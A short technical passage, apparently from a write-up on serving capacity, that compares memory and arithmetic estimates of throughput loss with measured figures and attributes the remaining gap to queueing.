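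Keeping estimates next to measurements also helps explain the result. The memory estimate allows for a 35% loss of capacity, but the measured loss is 15%. The average number of requests in progress is the request rate times the time each request takes, so at 6.8 requests per second, each would have to take 35 seconds to fill the 238 places. An answer takes about six seconds on an idle server, so memory probably isn't the limit here, although it could be for a service with much longer answers.

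The arithmetic estimate predicts a loss of about 10%. Queueing could explain much of the remaining gap. An operator who budgeted from the FLOP count alone would buy 11.4% more hardware and still miss the one-second limit at peak traffic.
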